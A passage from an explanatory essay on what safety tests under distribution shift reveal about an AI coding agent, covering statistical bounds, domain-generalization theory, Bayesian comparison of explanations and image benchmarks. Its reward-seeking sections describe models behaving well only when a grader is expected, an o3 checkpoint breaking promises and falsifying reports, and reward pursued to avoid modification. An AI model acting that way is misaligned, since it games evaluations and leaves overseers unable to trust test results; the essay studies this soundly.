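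A cruder method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the next shift comes from the same random process as the k tested ones, the chance that its failure rate is higher than all of theirs is at most 1/(k + 1), because each of the k + 1 shifts is equally likely to be the worst. This bound is 50% with one tested shift and 5% with 19.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) builds prediction intervals on this principle. In one experiment, the researchers predicted dopamine concentrations from the currents in 15 electrodes, treating each electrode as an environment with about 20,000 observations. In each of 100 trials, they trained on five randomly chosen electrodes and tested on the other ten. They wanted intervals that would contain most of the true values on a new electrode. When they required more than about 67% confidence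 that an interval would do so, one of their methods returned the full range of possible concentrations, from 0 to 2,000. The method had about 100,000 observations, but they came from only five electrodes, and it used some of those electrodes to fit its model and the rest to set the interval's width. With two left to set the width, the ranking argument allows a confidence of at most two thirds.

The team got shorter intervals by using just 30 labeled observations from the new electrode to adjust the width, although this helped little when the intervals had to cover nearly all values. Similarly, a small trial in the setting where a system will run can be more informative than another large test elsewhere. Thirty supervised episodes of the coding agent at the buyer's company would probably expose a frequent failure, but even if no failures appeared, the failure rate there could still be almost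 10%.

The guarantee from Duchi and colleagues holds on average over the environments that might come next. They also show that, without further assumptions, a useful guarantee for each particular environment is essentially impossible however many environments are tested, because the intervals would usually have to be infinitely wide. A good record at 299 randomly chosen companies can reassure the developer about customers in general, but a customer with an unusual code base would still have reason to test the agent on its own code.

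### When the shifts are hand-picked

Every figure above for untested shifts assumes that the evaluator drew the tested ones at random from the population the claim covers. Developers more often choose shifts that are easy to build, or that resemble problems they already know about. In that case, ten clean shifts don't support the conclusion that at most 26% of shifts are bad. The true share could be above or below 26%, and the formula can't be used to determine which.

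Some conclusions don't require the shifts to be sampled at random. The 0.3% bound on the tested code base holds however the developer chose the company, provided the episodes are a fair sample of the work there. A failure on a single shift is also enough to refute a claim that there are no bad shifts.

Hand-picked shifts can be better evidence than random ones if the evaluator picks hard cases. If the agent behaves well at the companies with the messiest file systems and the vaguest instructions, it will presumably behave well at tidier ones. But the evaluator has to know what is hard for the agent, which may not be what looks hard to a person.

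A large sample can also contain less variety than its size suggests. If the developer tests ten companies that all use Linux, none of them can reveal the problem with Windows junctions. In the model, companies fall into families, and the uncertainty caused by variance between families shrinks only as the sample includes more families, so it is as large with ten companies from one family as with one company.

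A developer can make the sampling premise at least partly true by drawing at random from a list of the companies that have signed up. The conclusion then covers the companies on that list, but not necessarily next year's customers. Random sampling also offers little protection against people who deliberately look for bad shifts. If 1% of possible prompts get past a model's safety training, ordinary users may seldom come across one, but an attacker can keep trying until one works.

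### Theory on the number of environments

Researchers on *domain generalization* study how to train a system on data from several sources, called domains, so that it works on a new one. They use the same two-level model, which *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits to Baxter. The paper's motivating example is a program that sorts blood cells by type, where the distribution of measurements differs somewhat between patients. The training patients and the new patient are random draws from one population.

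Their main theorem limits how far the average error on the training data can be from the expected error on a new domain. Part of the limit shrinks as the data from each domain grow. The rest shrinks only with the number of domains N, in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many domains. Because this is only an upper limit, a better method might need fewer domains.

Wang, Wu and Zhang prove in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that, even with unlimited data from each training domain, there are problems on which no method can reduce the remaining error faster than in proportion to 1/E. Here E is the number of training domains. On the hardest problems, the limit is 1/√E. They point out that the seven image datasets in DomainBed, a widely used benchmark, have only three to six domains each.

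Other experiments used images of colored digits, where color helped predict the label to a degree that varied between domains. In the test domain, color did not help. Standard training reached 67.0% accuracy with four training domains, 72.3% with ten, 73.9% with 48 and 74.4% with 192. The best possible accuracy was about 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The first few extra domains helped a lot and later ones much less, at least when domains differ in only one property.

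These results are about adding training domains, which can make a system better, rather than adding test domains, which gives a better estimate of how good it is. An agent trained on 1,000 code bases may well be safer than one trained on ten, and this is a reason for a more optimistic prior, but testing it on one new code base still gives only one test result.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) considers an evaluator who has a known list of m environments and wants to estimate the system's average error in each one to within ε. The paper proves that in the worst case this takes a number of tests proportional to m/ε². The proof uses unrelated environments that act like separate, slightly biased coins. Flipping one coin gives no information about the others, so an evaluator with too few flips for all of them can't tell which way at least one coin is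 biased. Estimating only the error in the worst environment doesn't help, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment that is.

If the agent's failure rate on any listed shift were above 0.3%, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes on that shift without a failure. So 1,000 failure-free episodes on each listed shift support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent's failure rate is no higher than 0.3% on any of them. For a list of 100 shifts, that requires 100,000 episodes.

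The evaluator can need far fewer tests if the environments overlap. In Wu and colleagues' method, the evaluator draws test cases from one common source and reuses every result for all the environments. For each environment, a case gets more weight if it is more common there than in the source, and less if it is rarer. The number of tests needed then depends mainly on how well a single source can cover all the environments, which they measure with a quantity called the χ²-radius. If the radius stays the same, going from 10 environments to 1,000 less than doubles the number of tests that is enough for 95% confidence, whereas without overlap that number would increase a hundredfold.

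For the coding agent, this would work for companies that assign the same kinds of task in different proportions. It wouldn't help with a company whose file system contains something the others lack. The evaluator also has to know how common each kind of case is in each environment. Wu and colleagues assume this knowledge, but evaluators of real deployments seldom have it.

A much more pessimistic result applies to claims that a system follows a rule without exception. It covers systems that give a yes or no answer to every string of n bits and that a small logic circuit could implement. An evaluator who can only observe answers must try more than a quarter of all 2ⁿ possible inputs to distinguish, with reasonable reliability, a system that never fails from one that fails on a single input. This holds even if the circuit can be described in far fewer than 2ⁿ bits, because its one failure could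 be on any input.

Knowing more about the system can change this. Wu and colleagues give the example of a system known to compute a parity, meaning it checks whether some fixed set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests would almost certainly rule out the wrong ones and thus settle how the system behaves on every other input. Wu and colleagues expect the negative result to extend to neural networks, which have no comparable guarantee. How much a few tests show about a neural network therefore depends on which patterns of behavior are plausible for it.

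## Which explanations of safe behavior a passed test rules out

The coding agent's 1,000 clean episodes have at least three possible explanations. The agent may have learned the intended rule, not to delete files without permission. It may have learned a proxy that matches the rule at that company. Or it may do whatever it expects to be rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. All three agents could produce the same clean record and then behave differently at the next company, so the record is informative only to the extent that it makes some of these explanations less likely than others.

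### How a clean record changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. For two explanations A and B and a test result E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The left side is the odds of A against B after the test, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The second factor, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the result is under A than under B. Langosco and colleagues use the same rule to infer which reward an agent appears to pursue from its behavior in their formal account of misgeneralization.

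Suppose that in training, every file the agent had to leave alone was under version control, meaning that software kept its earlier copies. The agent could then have learned not to delete files under version control, which is a proxy for the intended rule. If the new company also keeps all its files under version control, both rules lead to a clean record. The likelihood ratio is then 1 however many episodes are run, as it was for the agents tested with the coin against the wall.

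Now suppose that half of the tasks at the new company involve a stray file outside version control, and that an agent following the proxy deletes it. Such an agent gets through ten episodes without a violation with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. An agent following the intended rule always does, so ten clean episodes count 1,024 to 1 against the proxy. An agent that seeks whatever the grader rewards also passes all ten, because it expects the grader to penalize violations. With invented starting probabilities, the result is:

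| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of ten clean episodes | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 50% | 1 | 83.3% |
| Version-control proxy | 40% | 1/1,024 | 0.07% |
| Seeks what the grader rewards | 10% | 1 | 16.7% |

The odds of the intended rule against reward-seeking are 5 to 1 both before and after the test. Reward-seeking still becomes more probable, because it gains part of the probability that the proxy lost. More episodes of this kind can't raise the probability of the intended rule above 83.3%.

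Evaluators seldom know whether a shift separates the rule from a proxy. Suppose a given shift has a one in five chance of making some unknown proxy fail half the time, and that otherwise the proxy passes. The proxy would then produce a clean record on that shift with a probability of at least 0.8, so a clean record favors the rule over the proxy by at most 1.25 to 1. Clean records on ten such shifts, each with an independent chance of exposing the proxy, favor the rule by at most about 9 to 1. But the chances are hardly independent if one team picked all ten shifts and overlooked the same thing each time.

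### Why one failure outweighs one pass

If an agent following the intended rule never deletes a file without permission, a single violation rules out the explanation that the agent follows that rule. But real agents make mistakes, so one that learned the right rule might still slip once in 1,000 episodes. At that rate, a violation is 500 times as probable under the version-control proxy as under the rule. A clean episode is only about twice as probable under the rule as under the proxy, so it takes about nine clean episodes to offset the evidence from one violation.

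The intended rule makes violations very rare, so one violation is strong evidence against it. But most proxies also allow plenty of good behavior, so a clean episode is only weak evidence against them.

A violation doesn't show which explanation is correct. For example, the CoinRun agent's failure when the coin was moved was consistent with both a goal of moving right and a goal of reaching the end wall. A violation may also have a cause other than a wrong goal. The agent may have misread a file path, or the scoring rule may have counted a permitted deletion as a violation.

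Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization to exclude mere incompetence. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behavior must be more probable, on average, under a mixture of agents pursuing various goals than under a mixture of arbitrary programs. An agent that runs skillfully past the coin meets the second condition, but one that jitters in place probably doesn't.

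### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have long discussed a more general form of this question. According to the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. In *Probability and Evidence* (1982), Paul Horwich explained that varied evidence does this by ruling out more rival hypotheses. Many different curves fit a cluster of points on a graph, but far fewer fit points spread across the whole graph.

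In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman argues that a new result adds less evidence the better earlier results predict it. After 999 clean episodes at one company, the next is almost certain to be clean whatever the agent has learned, so it adds little evidence. The first episode at a very different company is harder to predict and can add more.

Both accounts make variety depend on the hypotheses under consideration. On Horwich's account, testing the agent in ten companies from ten industries adds little if no plausible rival hypothesis predicts that it would behave differently among them. Testing it in two companies that differ only in whether they use version control could be much more useful if a plausible rival does predict a difference.

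The thesis has exceptions. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modeled reports from instruments that may be unreliable. In a simple case, each instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument reports positive exactly when the hypothesis is true, while an unreliable one reports positive at random, 20% of the time. Two positive reports from one instrument favor the hypothesis by about 3.8 to 1, but positive reports from two separate instruments favor it by only 2.4 to 1. An unreliable instrument would seldom report positive twice, so a second positive report from the same instrument is evidence that it works.

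François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. Suppose an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer, with a 20% chance that this answer is positive. Two positive reports from one instrument then favor the hypothesis by only 1.6 to 1, while two from separate instruments still favor it by 2.4 to 1, so varied evidence is again stronger. But Claveau also found that when sources are partly independent, more independence can still weaken the confirmation. In 2019 Claveau and Olivier Grenier found further exceptions and concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

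Claveau's stuck instrument describes most safety tests better than Bovens and Hartmann's random instrument does. If the rule and the proxy agree on a shift, a model that follows either one passes every time, so repeating the test is useless. The random instrument is more like an erratic scorer, such as a language model that judges transcripts inconsistently. Evaluators have good reason to use one scorer repeatedly until they know how erratic it is.

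### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives similar advice without assigning probabilities to explanations. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she says a claim has passed a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

A single test can therefore be severe for one claim and not for another. Passing ten episodes with stray files severely tests the claim that the agent isn't following the version-control proxy, because an agent following it would have had a 99.9% chance of failing at least once. But a reward-seeking agent would also have passed, so these episodes don't test whether the agent is seeking reward.

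Mayo also cares about how a result was produced. Suppose a developer tests 20 saved versions of a model, all of them unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. There is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. If the developer releases that version and reports only its result, the pass is weak evidence of safety, although the same pass by a single version chosen in advance would be fairly good evidence. A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion by considering how probable the whole report was, including how the result was selected.

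Bayesians object that a claim can be false in many ways, and that calculating an overall chance of detecting its falsity requires weights for those ways, which amount to prior probabilities. Mayo's answer is to test for one specific error at a time. An evaluator can do this without settling the dispute. The report on the coding agent could list each proxy its developer considered, along with the chance that the tests would have exposed it. Under either philosophy, the list would omit any proxy that nobody thought of.

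### Equal scores, different models

Machine learning researchers have found the same problem in trained models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with the same procedure, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about a tenth of a percentage point on the standard test and more than two points on pixelated images.

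The team found the same pattern in medical models that read photographs of the retina. The models did about equally well on pictures from familiar types of camera, but differed more on a type missing from training. The ordinary held-out score had a likelihood ratio near 1 between these models, while scores on the new camera type could distinguish them. The team recommends such *stress tests*, which check for particular properties that a model needs in use.

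A stress test requires a guess about what might go wrong. Another line of research tries to get the same information from data collected in several environments. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) relies on the idea that the direct causes of an outcome predict it in the same way everywhere, as long as nothing that changes between environments acts on the outcome itself. A feature that is only correlated with the outcome may predict it well in one environment and badly in another. The method tests every subset of the available features, keeps those whose relation to the outcome appears the same in all environments, and reports only the features that appear in every subset it kept.

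With a single environment, every subset passes because there is no second environment to compare it with. Even the empty subset passes, so the method reports no causes, however large the dataset. This result is sensible because, in a single environment, a proxy that always accompanies the cause looks just as stable as the cause.

### How many environments identify the misleading features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) calculates how many environments a learner needs in a simplified setting. Each label is +1 or −1. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and d others are misleading because their relation to the label changes. Each feature follows a bell curve around an average that depends on the label. The learner has unlimited data from each of E training environments and looks for a combination of features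 that predicts the label equally well everywhere.

Such a learner can be fooled. In environment e, let μₑ be the list of the misleading features' averages when the label is +1, and σₑ² their variance. A weighted sum of these features, with weights w, has the same relation to the label in every training environment if, for some constant c,

w · μₑ = c σₑ² for every e

This gives one equation per environment, with d weights to choose. If E is no larger than d, a solution generally exists, and the learner can't distinguish this misleading combination from the genuine features. Using the combination also lowers the learner's training error. If E is larger than d and the environments differ enough, no such combination exists, and a linear learner finds the right features. With 100 misleading features, this requires at least 101 environments.

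These numbers depend on the assumptions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022) presents another method that, in a similar model, needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d. But Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the learner can use curved relations as well as linear ones, even more than d environments may not be enough. A predictor can look almost invariant in training and still rely on misleading features in a sufficiently different environment.

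This counting applies to training. Testing a finished model can be much easier, because its weights w are fixed and satisfy the equation only for the training environments. The equation will almost certainly fail in a new environment where all the misleading features have changed at random, so one held-out shift could reveal the problem, given enough data. But if the new environment changes only a few features, and the model gives those little weight, the test provides no evidence about the others.

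*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, by Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, makes the directions of change explicit. The outcome it studies is a weighted sum of inputs plus noise, where hidden factors may link the noise to the inputs. The inputs shift between environments, but nothing shifts the hidden factors or acts on the outcome directly. The training data then determine the true weights only along the directions in which the inputs shifted. Along any other direction, different weights fit all the training data exactly.

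In a linear model, the training data determine the worst-case error when test shifts follow only directions seen in training. If the shifts include a new direction, the data give only a range of possible worst-case errors. In experiments by Kostin and colleagues, existing robustness methods fell further short of the best achievable result as the share of new directions grew. Neural networks are not linear, but an evaluator can still check which directions a set of tests leaves out.

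### Reward-seeking as a rival explanation

A model that relies on the version-control proxy fails once a test includes stray files. Reward-seeking is harder to expose because a reward-seeking model adapts to the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition also counts the monitors of deployed models as graders. It does not cover a model whose actions merely happen to earn reward.

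The usual way to correct a proxy goal is to add training cases where it differs from the intended goal. Moving the coin during training fixed the CoinRun agent this way. But if the grader scores the new cases correctly, an agent that correctly predicts the grader also gets full reward, so training doesn't correct it. Likewise, a reward-seeker can pass any test shift on which it expects a grader to reward the intended behavior, whether evaluators try one or 1,000.

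A reward-seeker becomes dangerous when the grader is absent, mistaken or no longer able to affect it. With no grader, nothing keeps its behavior in line with what the developers intended. It may still behave well, for instance by doing what it thinks a good grader would have wanted, but the passed tests are no evidence that it will.

To separate the explanations, a test needs a case where the model believes that the grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another. Telling the model this in the prompt works badly. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, models recognized the stated preference as a test, and one sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

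The team instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy of a model learned from the documents that graders prefer one coding style and users another, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the model serves its users, both copies should follow the users' preference, and if it seeks reward, both should follow the graders'. An earlier version changed beliefs about only one party's preference, and it failed because models inferred that the other parties shared that preference.

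To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On four coding evaluations, the method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained rather than to the measurement. That is plausible, since the original model already favored the grader, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

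They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then complete the assignment only by breaking the promise. These are the rates of broken promises:

| Saved version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
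|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The 87% indicates that much of the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Someone who saw only its 9% might think it was fairly honest, and more honest than the early version. The two versions differed in a similar way on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

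On coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, averaged over 14 evaluations, though the rise was uncertain on some of them. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties, such as users and leadership, against each other.

The results are about o3 without its safety training and about coding tasks, and the team treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. The results also may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports a course project that tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

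A test that separates reward-seeking from following the intended rule still can't tell some other explanations apart. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means, for example to keep developers from modifying it. Their method can't distinguish the two, although a model that pursues reward only as a means has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect what it cares about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

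### Whether varied training makes reward-seeking more likely

Ordinary tests can't change the odds of reward-seeking relative to the intended rule, so the starting odds matter a great deal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to think about these odds. Reinforcement learning strengthens any patterns inside a model, including motivations, that lead to rewarded actions.

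A trait can even spread without affecting reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A trait could not spread if no available action displayed it.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when reward-seeking would become dominant. In each episode, the simulated agent either reasons about the reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Whichever approach gets more reward becomes more frequent, and the agent improves faster at the approach it uses more. Improvement in one environment also carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward has an average advantage at the start and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills, adding environments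 helps it become dominant. With enough variety in training, it can become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. Reward-seeking also isn't the only thing that carries over between environments; arithmetic does too, as one reader commented under the post. The same reader suggested that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on specific skills, training might just improve those skills.

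The model's tendencies before reinforcement learning could also matter. A toy model in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how training can amplify those that are already strong.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), whose coauthors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal treatment. It presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

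Training the coding agent at 1,000 companies would make the version-control proxy much less likely, since some of those companies would have stray files. But if varied training favors reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, it could also make reward-seeking more likely relative to the intended rule. A clean record at the next company would then support the claim that the agent behaves well wherever it expects a grader, but would be weaker evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

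### The case that broad traits are simple

An optimist could reply that the evaluator should think the intended rule likely even before seeing the test result. On this view, training tends to find simple solutions, and a language model has already learned concepts such as honesty and permission from human writing. Strengthening one general disposition would be easier than building a separate habit for each kind of situation. If so, good behavior under one new shift is a sign of the general disposition, and the evaluator can expect good behavior under other shifts too.

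Some experimental evidence supports this, although it comes from a bad trait. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, found that language models trained to give harmful medical advice tended to become harmful in general. Keeping the harm within medicine took extra training pressure, and the general solution fitted the medical data better for the same amount of change to the model. For good traits, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report broad improvement in one open model but much weaker results in others.

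The intended rule isn't always the simplest one, however. Langosco and colleagues expect that proxies will often be easier to learn, because proxies may rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love, which are easier to pursue. In CoinRun, "go right" was apparently simpler than "go to the coin".

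The argument from simplicity is strongest against rules with odd exceptions, so it would justify lowering the version-control proxy's 40% starting probability in the earlier example. It is much weaker against reward-seeking, because "do what the grader rewards" is also a short, general rule, and a model that learned about honesty from human writing probably learned about exams and inspections from it too.

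## What benchmarks with many shifts found

Much of the empirical evidence on whether a system that handles one shift will also handle others comes from image classification. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers tested many thousands of models under many different shifts. Newer models have overtaken most of these, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The relationships between results under different shifts are still informative, partly because classifiers make enough mistakes for researchers to measure the differences well.

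### Artificial and natural changes

The easiest way to test an image classifier under a shift is to alter the test pictures by computer, for instance by adding noise, blur or fake snow. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues asked whether models that withstand such synthetic shifts also withstand natural ones, where the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included the new ImageNet test set that Recht's team had collected, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and neighboring frames from videos.

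A more accurate model usually does better on any test, so the team first removed that advantage. It fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. A model's *effective robustness* is then

ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test)

A model with effective robustness ρ = 0 does exactly as well under the shift as its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Effective robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted effective robustness on Recht's test set. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to fool a model. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, but not reliably. In the best case it cut the accuracy drop on Recht's test set from 8.6 points to 7.5, while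 one network trained on 300 times the usual data showed no benefit.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed part of this in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every technique that helped with synthetic corruptions also helped with these. They also cited an analysis by Engstrom and colleagues, who corrected for biases in how Recht's team had collected its images and estimated the accuracy drop at 3.6%, compared with the original 11 to 14%. Much of the apparent fragility may therefore have come from how the test images were collected.

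The disagreement about synthetic changes is smaller than it looks. Artificial blur is nearly the same as real blur, whereas Taori and colleagues averaged over many corruptions and compared the result with quite different natural shifts. They too found that some individual corruptions, including blur, tracked natural shifts better than others did.

Another dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues changes one condition at a time. The networks learned to identify types of business from Google Street View pictures of storefronts, taken in 2019 in the United States, Canada and Mexico with a new camera system. These are the error rates of a standard network:

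| Test pictures | Error |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 27.2% |
| Older camera system | 28.6% |
| Taken in 2017 | 27.7% |
| Taken in 2018 | 28.3% |
| Taken in France | 56.7% |

A developer who had tested the older camera and both earlier years would have had three good results and no sign that the network would do badly in France. The team tried four ways of altering the training images to make the network more robust, and none brought the French error below 55%. A person might have guessed which shift would matter, because French storefronts look different, while the researchers could find no consistent sign of the camera or the year in the images.

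No technique helped on every shift studied. Larger networks did better on blurry photographs and on paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, but hardly any better on clothing pictures that varied in size, viewpoint and zoom. Pretraining on about ten times as many labeled pictures helped with blur but barely helped with renditions.

### How benchmarks choose their shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. They include tissue images from five hospitals, wildlife photographs from 323 cameras, and computer code from 8,421 repositories. On all ten, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse under the shift, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. One model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa, although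 its training data covered both.

WILDS does not show how often real shifts cause large drops, because Koh and colleagues kept a dataset only if its shift substantially lowered performance. They describe several that they left out because the shift did not, including road scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users. This selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it removes the cases needed to estimate how often a model copes with a new shift.

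Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, created their shifts more systematically. They trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets. In the training data, either a feature such as color was correlated with the correct label, or some of its values were rare or missing. In the test data, all values were equally common and unrelated to the label.

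Several methods improved on standard training, but the best one depended on the dataset and the shift. When a feature was misleadingly correlated with the label, the best method was to add training images in which another network had changed that feature. When some values of a feature were rare, pretraining on ImageNet worked best on average, but it often didn't help on the tissue and wildlife images. Results could also change when two features swapped roles. On a dataset of simple drawn figures, every method worked perfectly on unseen shapes when the task was to name the color, but not on unseen colors when the task was to name the shape. Wiles and colleagues concluded that the dataset alone isn't enough to predict which method will do best.

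### DomainBed and leave-one-domain-out testing

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for making models work on new domains, but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built the DomainBed suite to compare such methods fairly. Each of its seven image datasets has several domains, such as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They evaluated nine methods with *leave-one-domain-out* testing, which means training on all domains but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this until each domain has been left out once. They tried 20 random choices of training settings each time and ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

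One of the nine methods was plain training, which pools the data from all training domains and minimizes the average error. The other eight were meant to do better on new domains, but none beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the final networks. Plain training also beat the best previously published averages on four common datasets, probably because of a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Wiles and colleagues later found bigger gains over plain training, but these came mostly from pretraining and altered training images, and the specialized methods again added little.

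The averages hide large differences between domains. On the dataset with four styles, models given plain training on three styles and tested on the fourth correctly classified 97.8% of photographs, 88.1% of art, 79.1% of sketches and 78.0% of cartoons. A researcher who held out only photographs would have measured an error rate of 2.2%, a tenth of the rate on cartoons. Applying the earlier formula for predicting the next shift to these four results gives a 95% range for accuracy on a fifth style of 53% to the maximum of 100%. This range is only a rough guide, because each result came from a different network and the styles were not a random sample.

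### Which data select the model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three kinds of data for choosing among 20 candidate settings for each method. The table gives average accuracy for plain training and for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. It also gives both methods' results on Colored MNIST, a dataset of colored digits like those described earlier, except that color is misleading in one domain rather than just unhelpful.

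| Data used for the choice | Plain training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Plain training, colored digits | IRM, colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare pictures from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Pictures from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The best possible accuracy on these digits from shape alone is again about 75%, and guessing gives 50%. IRM therefore comes close to the best possible accuracy when the network is selected using pictures from the test domain, but does about as well as guessing when it is selected using spare training pictures. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) offers a likely reason for such gaps. Spare pictures from the training domains contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so networks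 that rely on those correlations get the highest scores. The data used for selection also determines which method looks better overall. IRM's small lead in the bottom row comes entirely from the colored digits, and on the other six datasets it is 1.8 points behind plain training.

Choosing networks by leaving out each training domain in turn did worse than choosing them with spare pictures, even though it seems the most sensible approach because it rewards networks for coping with an unfamiliar domain. Most of the difference comes from the colored digits, a dataset with only three domains. With one domain reserved for testing and another for choosing the network, only one is left for training, which isn't enough to show that color is unreliable.

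### How reuse weakens a test shift

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject selection on the test domain as a benchmarking method and ask researchers to label such results clearly. Such selection is a problem for two reasons. One is that the best of many versions may score well by luck, as in the earlier example of 20 unsafe ones. Scoring the chosen version on fresh cases from the same shift corrects this. DomainBed already does so, using a fifth of each domain's pictures to choose networks and different pictures for the final score. It also helps to limit how many times researchers can check test scores, or to add random noise to each reported score.

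Even so, the shift is no longer unfamiliar, because IRM was tuned with pictures from the test domain. The 70.2% is a fair estimate of how well IRM does when such pictures are available, but a poor estimate of how well it will do on a new domain without them.

Suppose the first version of the coding agent deletes files at the test company, and the developer keeps adjusting the training until a version gets a clean record there. The developer will end up with a clean record whether the adjustments taught the agent the intended rule or only something about that company. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is therefore close to 1, even if the final test uses new tasks. A single test at another company would be better evidence, as long as the developer hadn't used results from that company to adjust the agent.

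A test can also be hard because its examples were chosen for having fooled a model. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate networks scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate ones each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They describe a language test filtered in a similar way, on which the best score rose from 59% to 86% within two months. A new model that does well on examples an old model got wrong may just have different weaknesses.

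### Accuracy on the line

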